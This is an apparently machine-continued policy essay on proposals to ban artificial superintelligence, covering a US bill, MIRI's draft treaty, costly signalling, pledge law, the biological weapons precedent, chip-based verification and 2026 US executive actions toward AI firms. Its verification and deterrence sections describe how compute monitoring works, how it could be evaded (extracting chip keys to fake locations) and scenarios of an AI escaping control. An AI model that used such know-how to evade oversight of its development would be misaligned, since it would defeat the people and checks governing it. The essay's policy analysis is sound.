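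Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* repeats computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late to act. He is right about regulation in general. Judges, for example, decide what counts as a monopoly without a formula. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, so a law that imposes prison sentences needs clearer definitions than one that only requires licences. Congress could let experts decide the hard cases when they grant or refuse a licence, and reserve prison for people who train systems without one or lie to get one.

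The breadth of the definition matters more because the bill's ban is permanent, which can only mean that it lasts until Congress repeals it. The Statement sets out what would end its prohibition, but the bill has no control condition and leaves the reason for lifting the ban to a later majority in Congress. A government that used the bill to carry out a pledge would forbid more than it had promised to. It would also give companies less reason to work on control, since no proof of control would get them permission.

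By November Casar was considering a narrower bill. He posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, a day after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" on self-improvement alone and thought it might win some Republican votes.

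Recursive self-improvement is a more promising target than superintelligence, because a law could forbid something a company does without having to measure how intelligent its model is. Such a law would still be difficult to draft. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code, and a law would have to say whether that counts. A workable rule might bar AI systems from starting or redesigning a training run without approval from a named person, who would be liable for it. Companies could comply by having someone approve whatever the AI systems proposed, so the rule would also need to require that person to understand what they were approving.

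### The MIRI draft treaty

The fullest attempt to turn a prohibition into legal text is a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the treaty as an illustration for governments to negotiate from. The United States and China would lead a coalition that the researchers hope nearly every other country would join.

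Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and "prohibits and prevents all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". Prohibiting development means making it illegal, but preventing it means making sure it doesn't happen, so a government with a strict law and no inspectors would be in breach. The paper contrasts this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers promise not to hand over their weapons or help other countries get them. It argues that a promise not to help is too weak for superintelligence, because one success anywhere could endanger everyone.

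The draft treaty would therefore require every party to do what the Sanders bill tries to do in one country. It relies on governments to enforce its terms through existing and new legal powers, so it would bind private companies only as strongly as those national laws do.

Article I also forbids states to permit activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are low enough that nobody could train another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The Sanders pause would allow such a model because it starts at 10²⁵.

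The proposal restricts work so far short of superintelligence because nobody can predict how large a training run would produce a dangerous system. Its limits are also meant to stop development before anyone has trained such a system. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which takes much more intrusive policing.

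A fixed limit on computing power also permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. Soon after that, a company could train it within the treaty's limit. A single discovery can bring that date forward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

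For this reason the draft also restricts research into better AI methods, a restriction it calls controversial and "normally a bad idea". It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so governments could check on it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The treaty would permit specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but it would still limit what scientists may study, and an American court would probably want convincing evidence of the danger before allowing that.

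The draft's rule on chips is almost as intrusive. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would apply to many universities and small firms that have no plans to build a superintelligence.

The plan may also be going out of date. It was meant to halt progress before AI could substantially automate AI research, and METR's November estimate suggests that this is already happening to some degree at Anthropic. If so, a treaty limited to new training runs would come too late, and governments would also need to control the use of existing models.

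### What the treaty would cost

Its authors list five costs. The treaty would:

- give up beneficial AI capabilities;
- create some openings for authoritarian abuse;
- cede the American lead in AI;
- risk leaking sensitive information through inspections;
- impose costs on industry and financial markets.

The first of these is also the main complaint against the Sanders bill. Responding to the announcement for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, its president Daniel Castro called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

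Castro's objection is strongest against the precursor clause, which could take useful products away from people who already have them. The MIRI draft would instead let people keep using today's models, but it would stop nearly all improvement, by its own account possibly for decades. Its conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The losses over such a period could be very large, and a better treaty would say how often states must review the restrictions.

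The authors answer the objection about authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course is more dangerous. They say a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys it, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. But they also think that companies using current methods are unlikely to produce a superintelligence that obeys anybody, so by their own account a tyranny of owners is not the most likely outcome. The treaty's surveillance powers, by contrast, would exist from its first day, so the safeguards the authors propose, such as shared control among several countries and narrow legal authority, would need to be in place by then.

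The drawback Congress would notice most is that the United States would give up its lead. The paper's argument for accepting this is that nobody would win the race. Someone who fears Chinese dominance and puts the chance of losing control at 1%, rather than 10% or more, could reasonably refuse to give up the lead.

### Leaving the country, and acting alone

If one country banned superintelligence, its companies might move to another. Moving would be harder for a frontier developer than for a bank, because the developer needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. A government with influence over that supply chain could block sales to the company in its new home. The Sanders bill calls for export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad, and its ban on deployment would also keep the company's banned product out of the American market.

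Export controls, however, do nothing about chips already abroad. The MIRI paper says existing chips must be located even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored. Small companies could also move out of a law's reach more easily than large ones. OpenAI could hardly move its planned data centres, but a company as small as Safe Superintelligence could rent computing power wherever a government allowed it.

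The objection to acting alone is more serious. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, another country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. In both cases the rival would only have reached the point where the others stopped, and would still need an unknown amount of time to build superintelligence. Still, six months is a small gain for giving up the lead, and this is the strongest argument for a treaty.

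Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He has also said that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against relying on voluntary commitments, but it doesn't resolve what the United States should do if China continues development.

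Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Governments usually wait for an accident before they regulate a dangerous industry. Aviation became safe largely this way, because each crash killed a limited number of people and investigators could examine the wreckage. If a superintelligence got out of control, there might be nobody able to learn from it. The July breach did little lasting damage and left plenty of evidence, so governments can learn from it. A country that waits for a bigger accident may not get the chance to legislate afterwards.

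Miotti's argument supports passing a law early, but not all of the law has to take effect early. Congress could require licences and inspections at once, which would reduce the United States' lead only slightly, and write a prohibition that begins when China enacts a comparable one. American companies would know what was coming. Chinese negotiators would be bargaining over a law that had already passed, and would not have to wonder whether a president could get one through Congress. Congress would also need to specify who decides whether China's law is comparable. If the president alone decided, a president who opposed the ban could keep it from ever taking effect.

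## Whether other states could believe the pledge

If a prohibition took effect only when China passed a comparable one, it would never take effect unless each government believed the other. A rival has to judge whether a government means its promise and whether it could keep that promise. Kennedy's 1963 pledge on nuclear testing and the 2022 pledge on anti-satellite tests raised little doubt that the government could keep them, because they covered only its own actions. A pledge not to allow superintelligence also covers private companies, which do most of their work out of public view.

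Other states would need to believe that a government both wants to stop its companies and can, and it may convince them of only one. A future American president might sincerely want to stop Meta but lose the vote in Congress. The Chinese government could probably stop Alibaba, but Washington would wonder whether it wanted to.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government that planned to keep building superintelligence in secret would gain a great deal if its rivals stopped, so it would have good reason to sound sincere. Rivals therefore discount any statement that an insincere government could make just as easily. They look for a costly signal, an act that an insincere government would be unlikely to take because of what it would have to give up.

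The political scientist James Fearon worked out much of the theory for military crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled two leaders who can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down pays "audience costs", meaning punishment by people at home, and these grow as the confrontation goes on. Each side can therefore learn something from the other's willingness to continue in public. Three years later, Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of making a signal costly:

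- A leader ties hands by creating a cost that falls later, and only if the leader breaks the commitment. A president who campaigns on the pledge is tying hands, because voters could punish a reversal.
- A leader sinks costs by paying now, whatever happens afterwards. A government that bought a half-built AI data centre and demolished it would be sinking costs.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, partly because a government that keeps its word never incurs the cost of tied hands but always incurs a sunk cost. But tied hands also make war more likely, because leaders find it harder to back down. For a pledge, the equivalent danger is that a government keeps restraining its companies after a rival has broken out.

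Fearon was studying threats, so applying his theory to a pledge of restraint needs some care. When a rival challenges a threat, everyone can see whether the leader backs down. A pledge of restraint might be broken inside a data centre, and voters can't punish a violation they never hear about. Even if they do hear about it, they may not object, because people often care more about the policy than about the broken promise. Voters who wanted faster AI might thank a president for dropping the pledge. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal more clearly than authoritarian states. But an authoritarian leader can face audience costs too, if the elite can punish the leader and foreigners can see this. Washington can see very little of how the Chinese leadership deals with its own members.

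*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. Installment costs fall in the future whether or not anyone challenges the promise, such as ten years of salaries for AI inspectors. A later Congress could stop paying them, so this signal may need to be combined with tied hands. Reducible costs are paid now, but a government can recover them by keeping its word. For example, it might deposit $20 billion with a neutral country and get a tenth back each year that inspectors found no violation.

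Quek then tested all four in experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. These results suggest that a gesture such as a small government safety fund would do little to make a pledge believable, and that a refundable deposit deserves more attention than it gets. However, no government has tried such a deposit for AI, and people in an experiment have much less at stake than a defence ministry.

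Real signals usually mix these types. Slantchev argues that military actions both sink costs and tie hands. Passing a law does both too, because the government spends political capital on the vote and, to break its pledge later, has to repeal the law in public or be seen to ignore it. Joining an international inspection body might work similarly. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, lists creating commitments and serving as costly signals among the main ways such institutions might influence states.

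### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival puts the chance that a government is sincere at 30%. Out of 1,000 such governments, 300 would be sincere and 700 would not.

Suppose the government makes a bare declaration, and that 90% of sincere governments (270 of 300) and 60% of insincere ones (420 of 700) would do the same. Of the 690 governments that would make the declaration, 270 are sincere, so the rival's belief that this government is sincere rises from 30% to 39%.

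Suppose instead that the government passes a law binding its companies. Laws are hard to pass, so only half of the 300 sincere governments manage it, along with 5% of the 700 insincere ones. That leaves 150 sincere governments and 35 insincere ones, so the rival's belief that the government is sincere rises to 81%.

The difference comes from the ratio between the two rates. Sincere governments are 1.5 times as likely as insincere ones to make the declaration, and ten times as likely to pass the law. Even if only 5% of sincere governments and 0.5% of insincere ones managed to pass the law, belief would still rise to 81%.

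Other states can also learn from what a government doesn't do. Of the 310 governments that refuse to make the declaration, 30 are sincere (about 10%), compared with 150 of the 815 that fail to pass the law (about 18%). Refusing even to make the declaration therefore harms a government's reputation more than failing to pass the law.

The rival also has to estimate whether a sincere government could get its companies to comply. Suppose five companies could build a superintelligence and each independently complies with probability 0.9. The chance that all five comply is 59%. If inspections and penalties raise each company's probability to 0.98, that chance rises to 90%. With ten companies instead of five, the chances fall to 35% and 82%.

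Multiplying belief in sincerity by the chance of delivery gives the rival's overall confidence in the pledge.

| | Each company complies with probability 0.9 | Each company complies with probability 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare declaration** (39% sincere) | 23% | 35% |
| **Law** (81% sincere) | 48% | 73% |

Other states could put the chance that the pledge is kept at 23% if it is a declaration that leaves the companies to their own judgement, under 50% if it is a poorly enforced law, and 73% if it is a law with serious enforcement. Whether 73% is enough depends on what a rival stands to lose. If it would lose three times as much from being deceived as it would gain from a kept promise, it should want at least 75%, so even the seriously enforced law falls just short.

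The calculation treats the five companies' decisions as independent, but the companies share incentives, and once one breaks the rule the others lose their main reason for waiting. Suppose there is a five-in-six chance that the industry is calm and each company complies with probability 0.98, and a one-in-six chance that a race breaks out and each complies with probability 0.5. Each company's overall probability of complying is still 0.9. Because violations tend to happen together, the chance that all five comply rises from 59% to 76%, but the chance that at least three break the rule also rises, from about 1% to about 8%.

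Shared incentives make both perfect compliance and a general collapse more likely. If a single superintelligence anywhere would be a disaster, the higher chance of perfect compliance is good news. But it shouldn't reassure a rival much, because that chance now depends on how likely a race is, which is harder to estimate than one company's record and depends partly on what the rival does.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

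A government can sometimes bind itself in international law just by making an announcement. The leading example concerns the nuclear devices that France exploded in the atmosphere over French Polynesia between 1966 and 1972. Australia and New Zealand took France to court, and in June 1973 the judges told it to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia while the case continued. France refused to take part in the proceedings and held two more series of tests. During 1974, the French president and his ministers said in several public statements that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere.

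In December 1974 the International Court of Justice (1974) held, by nine votes to six, that these statements had bound France. A public declaration, spoken or written, creates a legal duty if the state intends it to, even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. The judges also held that France had not kept an "arbitrary power of reconsideration". Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate that the French foreign minister's statement fell far short of an undertaking, so the judges found a firmer promise than Australia thought it had received.

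The judges may have had other motives for finding France's declaration binding. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, points out that they avoided ruling on whether the tests were illegal, and that nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling. France was also giving up little by then, since it had announced that it was ready to test underground. Although the case is good evidence that a declaration can be legally binding, it gives little reason to think that one can hold back a government that wants to go on.

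The limits of France's pledge on nuclear testing became clear in 1995, when France announced eight more tests in the South Pacific, all underground. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case. The court refused by twelve votes to three because France had promised only to stop testing in the atmosphere (*Request for an Examination of the Situation*, 1995). Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, objecting that New Zealand's complaint was about radioactive contamination, which underground tests could also cause.

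A pledge on superintelligence could fail in the same way. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a declaration creates duties only if its terms are clear and specific, and that if their scope is in doubt, they should be read narrowly. China's phrase "always under human control" is probably too vague to create a duty. A promise "not to build superintelligence" might create one but leave a government free to build anything it could describe as just short of superintelligence. A promise to allow no training run above a stated size would be much harder to evade.

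The Commission also said that when a state wants to withdraw, other governments should consider any terms the declaration contains about ending it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A control condition would count as a term about ending the declaration. A government that left one out might still argue, perhaps correctly, that a rival's breakthrough had changed the circumstances.

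A president, prime minister or foreign minister can make a binding declaration without asking a legislature, but one of the Commission's examples shows that it may be invalid under the country's own law. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent a note recognising Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later found void under Colombian law because he had no authority to make that commitment, but Colombia has not disputed that it is binding internationally. An American president could likewise make a promise about OpenAI that bound the United States internationally but that no American court would make OpenAI keep.

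Other states would have trouble enforcing a legally binding pledge. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Legal force would still give a state slightly more reason to keep the pledge, because other governments could call a breach unlawful and respond accordingly.

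### Who answers for a company

If the United States made a binding pledge and a private company built a superintelligence anyway, international law would not normally treat the company's conduct as the government's. In its 2001 commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission traces this rule to the murder of an international border commission on Greek soil in 1923. The jurists who examined the case said a state was responsible only if it had neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to catch the criminals.

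Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a government is responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The threshold is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua as American acts, even though the United States had armed and financed the rebels. A government would therefore not be responsible for what a company trained just because it bought the company's models or subsidised its power supply, but it probably would be if it directed the training project.

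For everything else, rivals have to rely on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under its jurisdiction from causing certain harms. The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and ordered controls on it. The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to climate change in July 2025. According to the extracts in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit private emissions. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* adds that the judges found that the Paris Agreement's duty of due diligence extends to private activities.

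A government might therefore have a duty to its neighbours to impose some regulation on dangerous AI, even if it never made a pledge. An AI system that escaped control would harm people in other countries at least as surely as sulphur fumes do. But no court has applied this duty to superintelligence, and judges would have to decide how foreseeable the harm was while experts still disagreed about it.

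Due diligence also requires only reasonable effort. A government that passed a strict law, paid for inspectors and was still deceived by a company might have met this duty, even though the company had built a superintelligence. The wording of a pledge therefore matters. A government that told rivals "we will take all reasonable steps" would be promising only effort. If it said "nobody under our jurisdiction will build it", it would be promising a result, and could not excuse a failure by pointing to how hard it had tried.

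Space law comes closer to the second kind of promise. During negotiations over the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments and the United States wanted to leave room for companies. They settled on Article VI, which makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires the state's "authorization and continuing supervision" of those companies. A party to the treaty therefore can't answer a complaint by blaming a private company.

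Governments carry out this duty mainly through licences, and firms have occasionally gone ahead without one. In late 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to authorise four tiny satellites made by Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because it feared that other operators could not track them. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018, and later paid a $900,000 penalty. Article VI gave other states a government to complain to, but it didn't prevent the launch. Four stray satellites are tolerable, but an unapproved AI training run might not be, so a similar clause for AI would need to require approval before training began and give a supervisor the power to stop any run that started without it.

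### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

The closest overall precedent is germ warfare, where a government pledged alone, a treaty followed, and the law on private conduct came last. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and pledged that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, whatever other countries did. He extended the pledge to toxins the following February, and the army destroyed the stocks between 1971 and 1973.

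By Fearon's standards this was a mixed signal. Destroying the stocks was a sunk cost, and officials let outsiders see it. But Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had little military value to a country with nuclear ones, so the United States gave up little. Soviet officials were not persuaded. Ken Alibek, once a senior manager of the Soviet programme, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their work more carefully.

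The American government did not fully comply either. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a laboratory storeroom despite the president's order. Nixon seems to have been sincere, but an agency under his direct command still failed to carry out his order, and a president has much less control over a private AI company.

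The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Article IV obliges each member to take the necessary measures, through its own constitutional processes, to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of these weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction. Britain passed a law to do this in 1974, before the treaty took effect. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the same two verbs for superintelligence.

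The United States took much longer. President George H. W. Bush signed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act in May 1990, more than twenty years after Nixon's pledge and fifteen after the treaty took effect. The act made it a federal crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. Possession without that intent was still legal under the act, so when an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995, prosecutors had to charge him with fraud over the order. Congress tightened the rules afterwards.

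The fifteen-year delay between the promise and the law did little harm, because hardly any private firm wanted to make germ weapons and there was nobody to sell them to. Several AI companies have raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence, so a similar delay would be far more dangerous. Harris's case suggests that the law should depend on what a company does rather than what it intends, since its intentions will usually be good.

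The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, which secretly developed germ weapons under the cover of a civilian drugs business. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the convention gave them no right to inspect, and complaints went to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

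Outsiders learned the scale of the programme mostly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year, when the treaty had been in force for seventeen years, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

Signing the convention was like making the bare declaration in the worked example, only worse. Nobody would inspect the signatories, so a government that intended to cheat could sign as readily as one that did not, and a signature should have changed a rival's belief very little. A law or treaty on superintelligence would have the same weakness if it provided no way of detecting violations. It would resemble the 81% case, but rivals should treat it as the 39% case.

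### What outsiders could check inside a laboratory

AI development is easier to check than biological weapons work in one respect. The Soviet Biopreparat programme could hide its work in ordinary-looking buildings, but the chips needed to train a large model are easier to trace and use a great deal of electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey how governments might use this. They advise tracking the chips themselves, because a data centre may be hard to find and many small ones can train a model together.

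Inspectors could begin at once with simple methods, such as visiting a data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. They could also estimate a chip's location by sending it signals from servers around the world and measuring how long it took to respond. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

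Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are doing. One answer is compute accounting, in which a company keeps a register of every job its chips run and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. The company must also show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. To rule one out, inspectors would have to verify almost all of the chips' activity. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of capacity. If inspectors verified 90% of its activity for a year, the rest would amount to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold for the pause in the Sanders bill. If they verified 99%, the rest would still exceed the 10²⁴ limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

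A more promising method is to limit the connections between chips. Groups of perhaps 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. They could still send text answers to customers, but a training run spread across many groups would be very inefficient. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology. They also favour secure add-on processors that could monitor a chip and destroy it if someone tampered with it, and think one version could be ready in under two years. Most of the other methods they describe need years of research.

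Their survey assumes that governments play a major part in AI projects and that well-funded states are trying to cheat. Verification is easier in some ways and harder in others when the laboratory is private. If the company cheats against its own government's wishes, the government has a strong reason to help foreign inspectors catch it. Staff can also talk to journalists, move to a competitor or sign open letters, as more than a thousand did in July. But a company will want to keep its trade secrets from foreign inspectors, and a Chinese inspector inside OpenAI could learn what American export controls are meant to keep from China. Both sides could evaluate finished models in sealed computing environments that run only code they have approved and don't reveal the model or the tests, but existing chips may not be secure enough to keep a determined government out.

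Even good inspectors would miss some things, and could more easily rule out a huge training run than notice a new idea like the one Safe Superintelligence is working on. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes, which the draft treaty would also use, to be effective. Pasechnik's defection from Biopreparat supports this view, although it came fifteen years after the programme began.

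Foreign governments can read American companies' safety reports, court filings and leaked memos, but China's laboratories disclose much less of their internal arguments. A Chinese official could probably judge fairly well whether OpenAI was obeying a law, while an American official would need inspections to judge whether Alibaba was, and would reasonably demand them before relying on any Chinese promise.

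### Sabotage as the alternative to trust

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states should deter one another by threatening sabotage instead of relying on promises. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang went on to lead Meta's superintelligence division. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for AI dominance would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would try to disable the project first. They might secretly corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres.

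The biological weapons case shows the appeal of this approach. A government that can stop its rival's project doesn't need to believe the rival is sincere, and a rival that knows this has less to gain from cheating. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

But deterrence depends on information almost as much as a pledge does. A state has to discover the dangerous project in time, and it could easily miss a small company or a self-improving system that advanced within weeks. It also has to avoid false alarms. If Chinese intelligence mistook an ordinary American training run for a bid for superintelligence, China might attack a private firm on American soil that had no way of negotiating with Beijing. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades learning to avoid such mistakes with nuclear weapons, which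 are much easier to count.

To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out in advance how they would escalate, to build AI infrastructure far from cities and to allow some transparency into data centres. Transparency would help a pledge just as much, since a government that showed its rivals what its companies' chips were doing would give them the evidence that the Soviet Union never had to provide.

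## What power governments already have over the companies

To show it is serious about a pledge, a government could start by enforcing it with the powers it already has, some of which are strong. In June 2026, one letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to cut off all its customers worldwide from its two best models. But the letter was about who could use the models, and no American official has a clear legal power to stop a company from training a model.

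### The June order and its secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could find security flaws. Under the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI systems are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare.

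The test would probably identify a system close to superintelligence, since such a system would be very good at hacking. But officials could do little about it under the order. Companies take part voluntarily, and under section 3(c) the scheme cannot be read as a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. That disclaimer covers only its own section of the order, so the government kept its other powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

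The public can't read the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government did this despite a September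 agreement with the group.

According to a leaked detail reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), cheaper open models would be exempt from the review. There are good reasons to spare small developers the trouble, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Keeping the framework secret also means it cannot make a US pledge more credible to Beijing, which has not seen the rules.

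### How one letter took two models offline

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June relied on export controls, the rules about sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad. It worked like this:

1. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a licence before a company exports certain technology.
2. Handing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
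3. Commerce can tell a single company, privately and in writing, that a particular export needs a licence. This is an "is informed" letter.
4. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, wherever that person was. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.
5. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

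Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China but had never used one so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Officials worried that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method it had seen turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

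The legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that nothing in the second rule obviously justifies requiring a licence for every foreigner. It also notes that Commerce had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

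Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view based on what customers receive. They get answers to their questions, but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The government's best reply is that a rival could train its own system on those answers, a process called distillation. But export rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer could, with enough effort, work out the source code from it. If that comparison is right, the possibility of distillation doesn't justify the letter.

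No court settled whether the requirement was legal. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and withdrew the requirement a week after the suit. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The government therefore got what it wanted in 18 days with a letter that might well have failed in court, because Anthropic obeyed first and negotiated afterwards.

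The letter left Anthropic free to train its next model, which matters to a government with a pledge to keep. It affected development only through its effect on staff. Frontier laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, so a rule that cut them off from unreleased models would slow the work. That rule would also be on firmer legal ground than the one about customers, because an employee who handles the weights has the technology itself. The project would still continue, because citizens and permanent residents could keep working on it.

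The same rule could undermine a pledge, because a Chinese or British inspector is also a foreign person. Without an exemption, the controls that kept foreigners away from a dangerous model would also keep out these inspectors, who would be there to check that the company had stopped improving it.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it did this at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the first group had around 20 partners and that the government approved each one. On 8 July the administration agreed to a general release, which came the next day.

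Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, thinks this amounts to licensing. In the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created such a system, but the administration now decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who may have it early and when everyone else may. OpenAI agreed to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for Lawfare, Conner asks which models the secret framework covers and whether companies may still share models with other governments.

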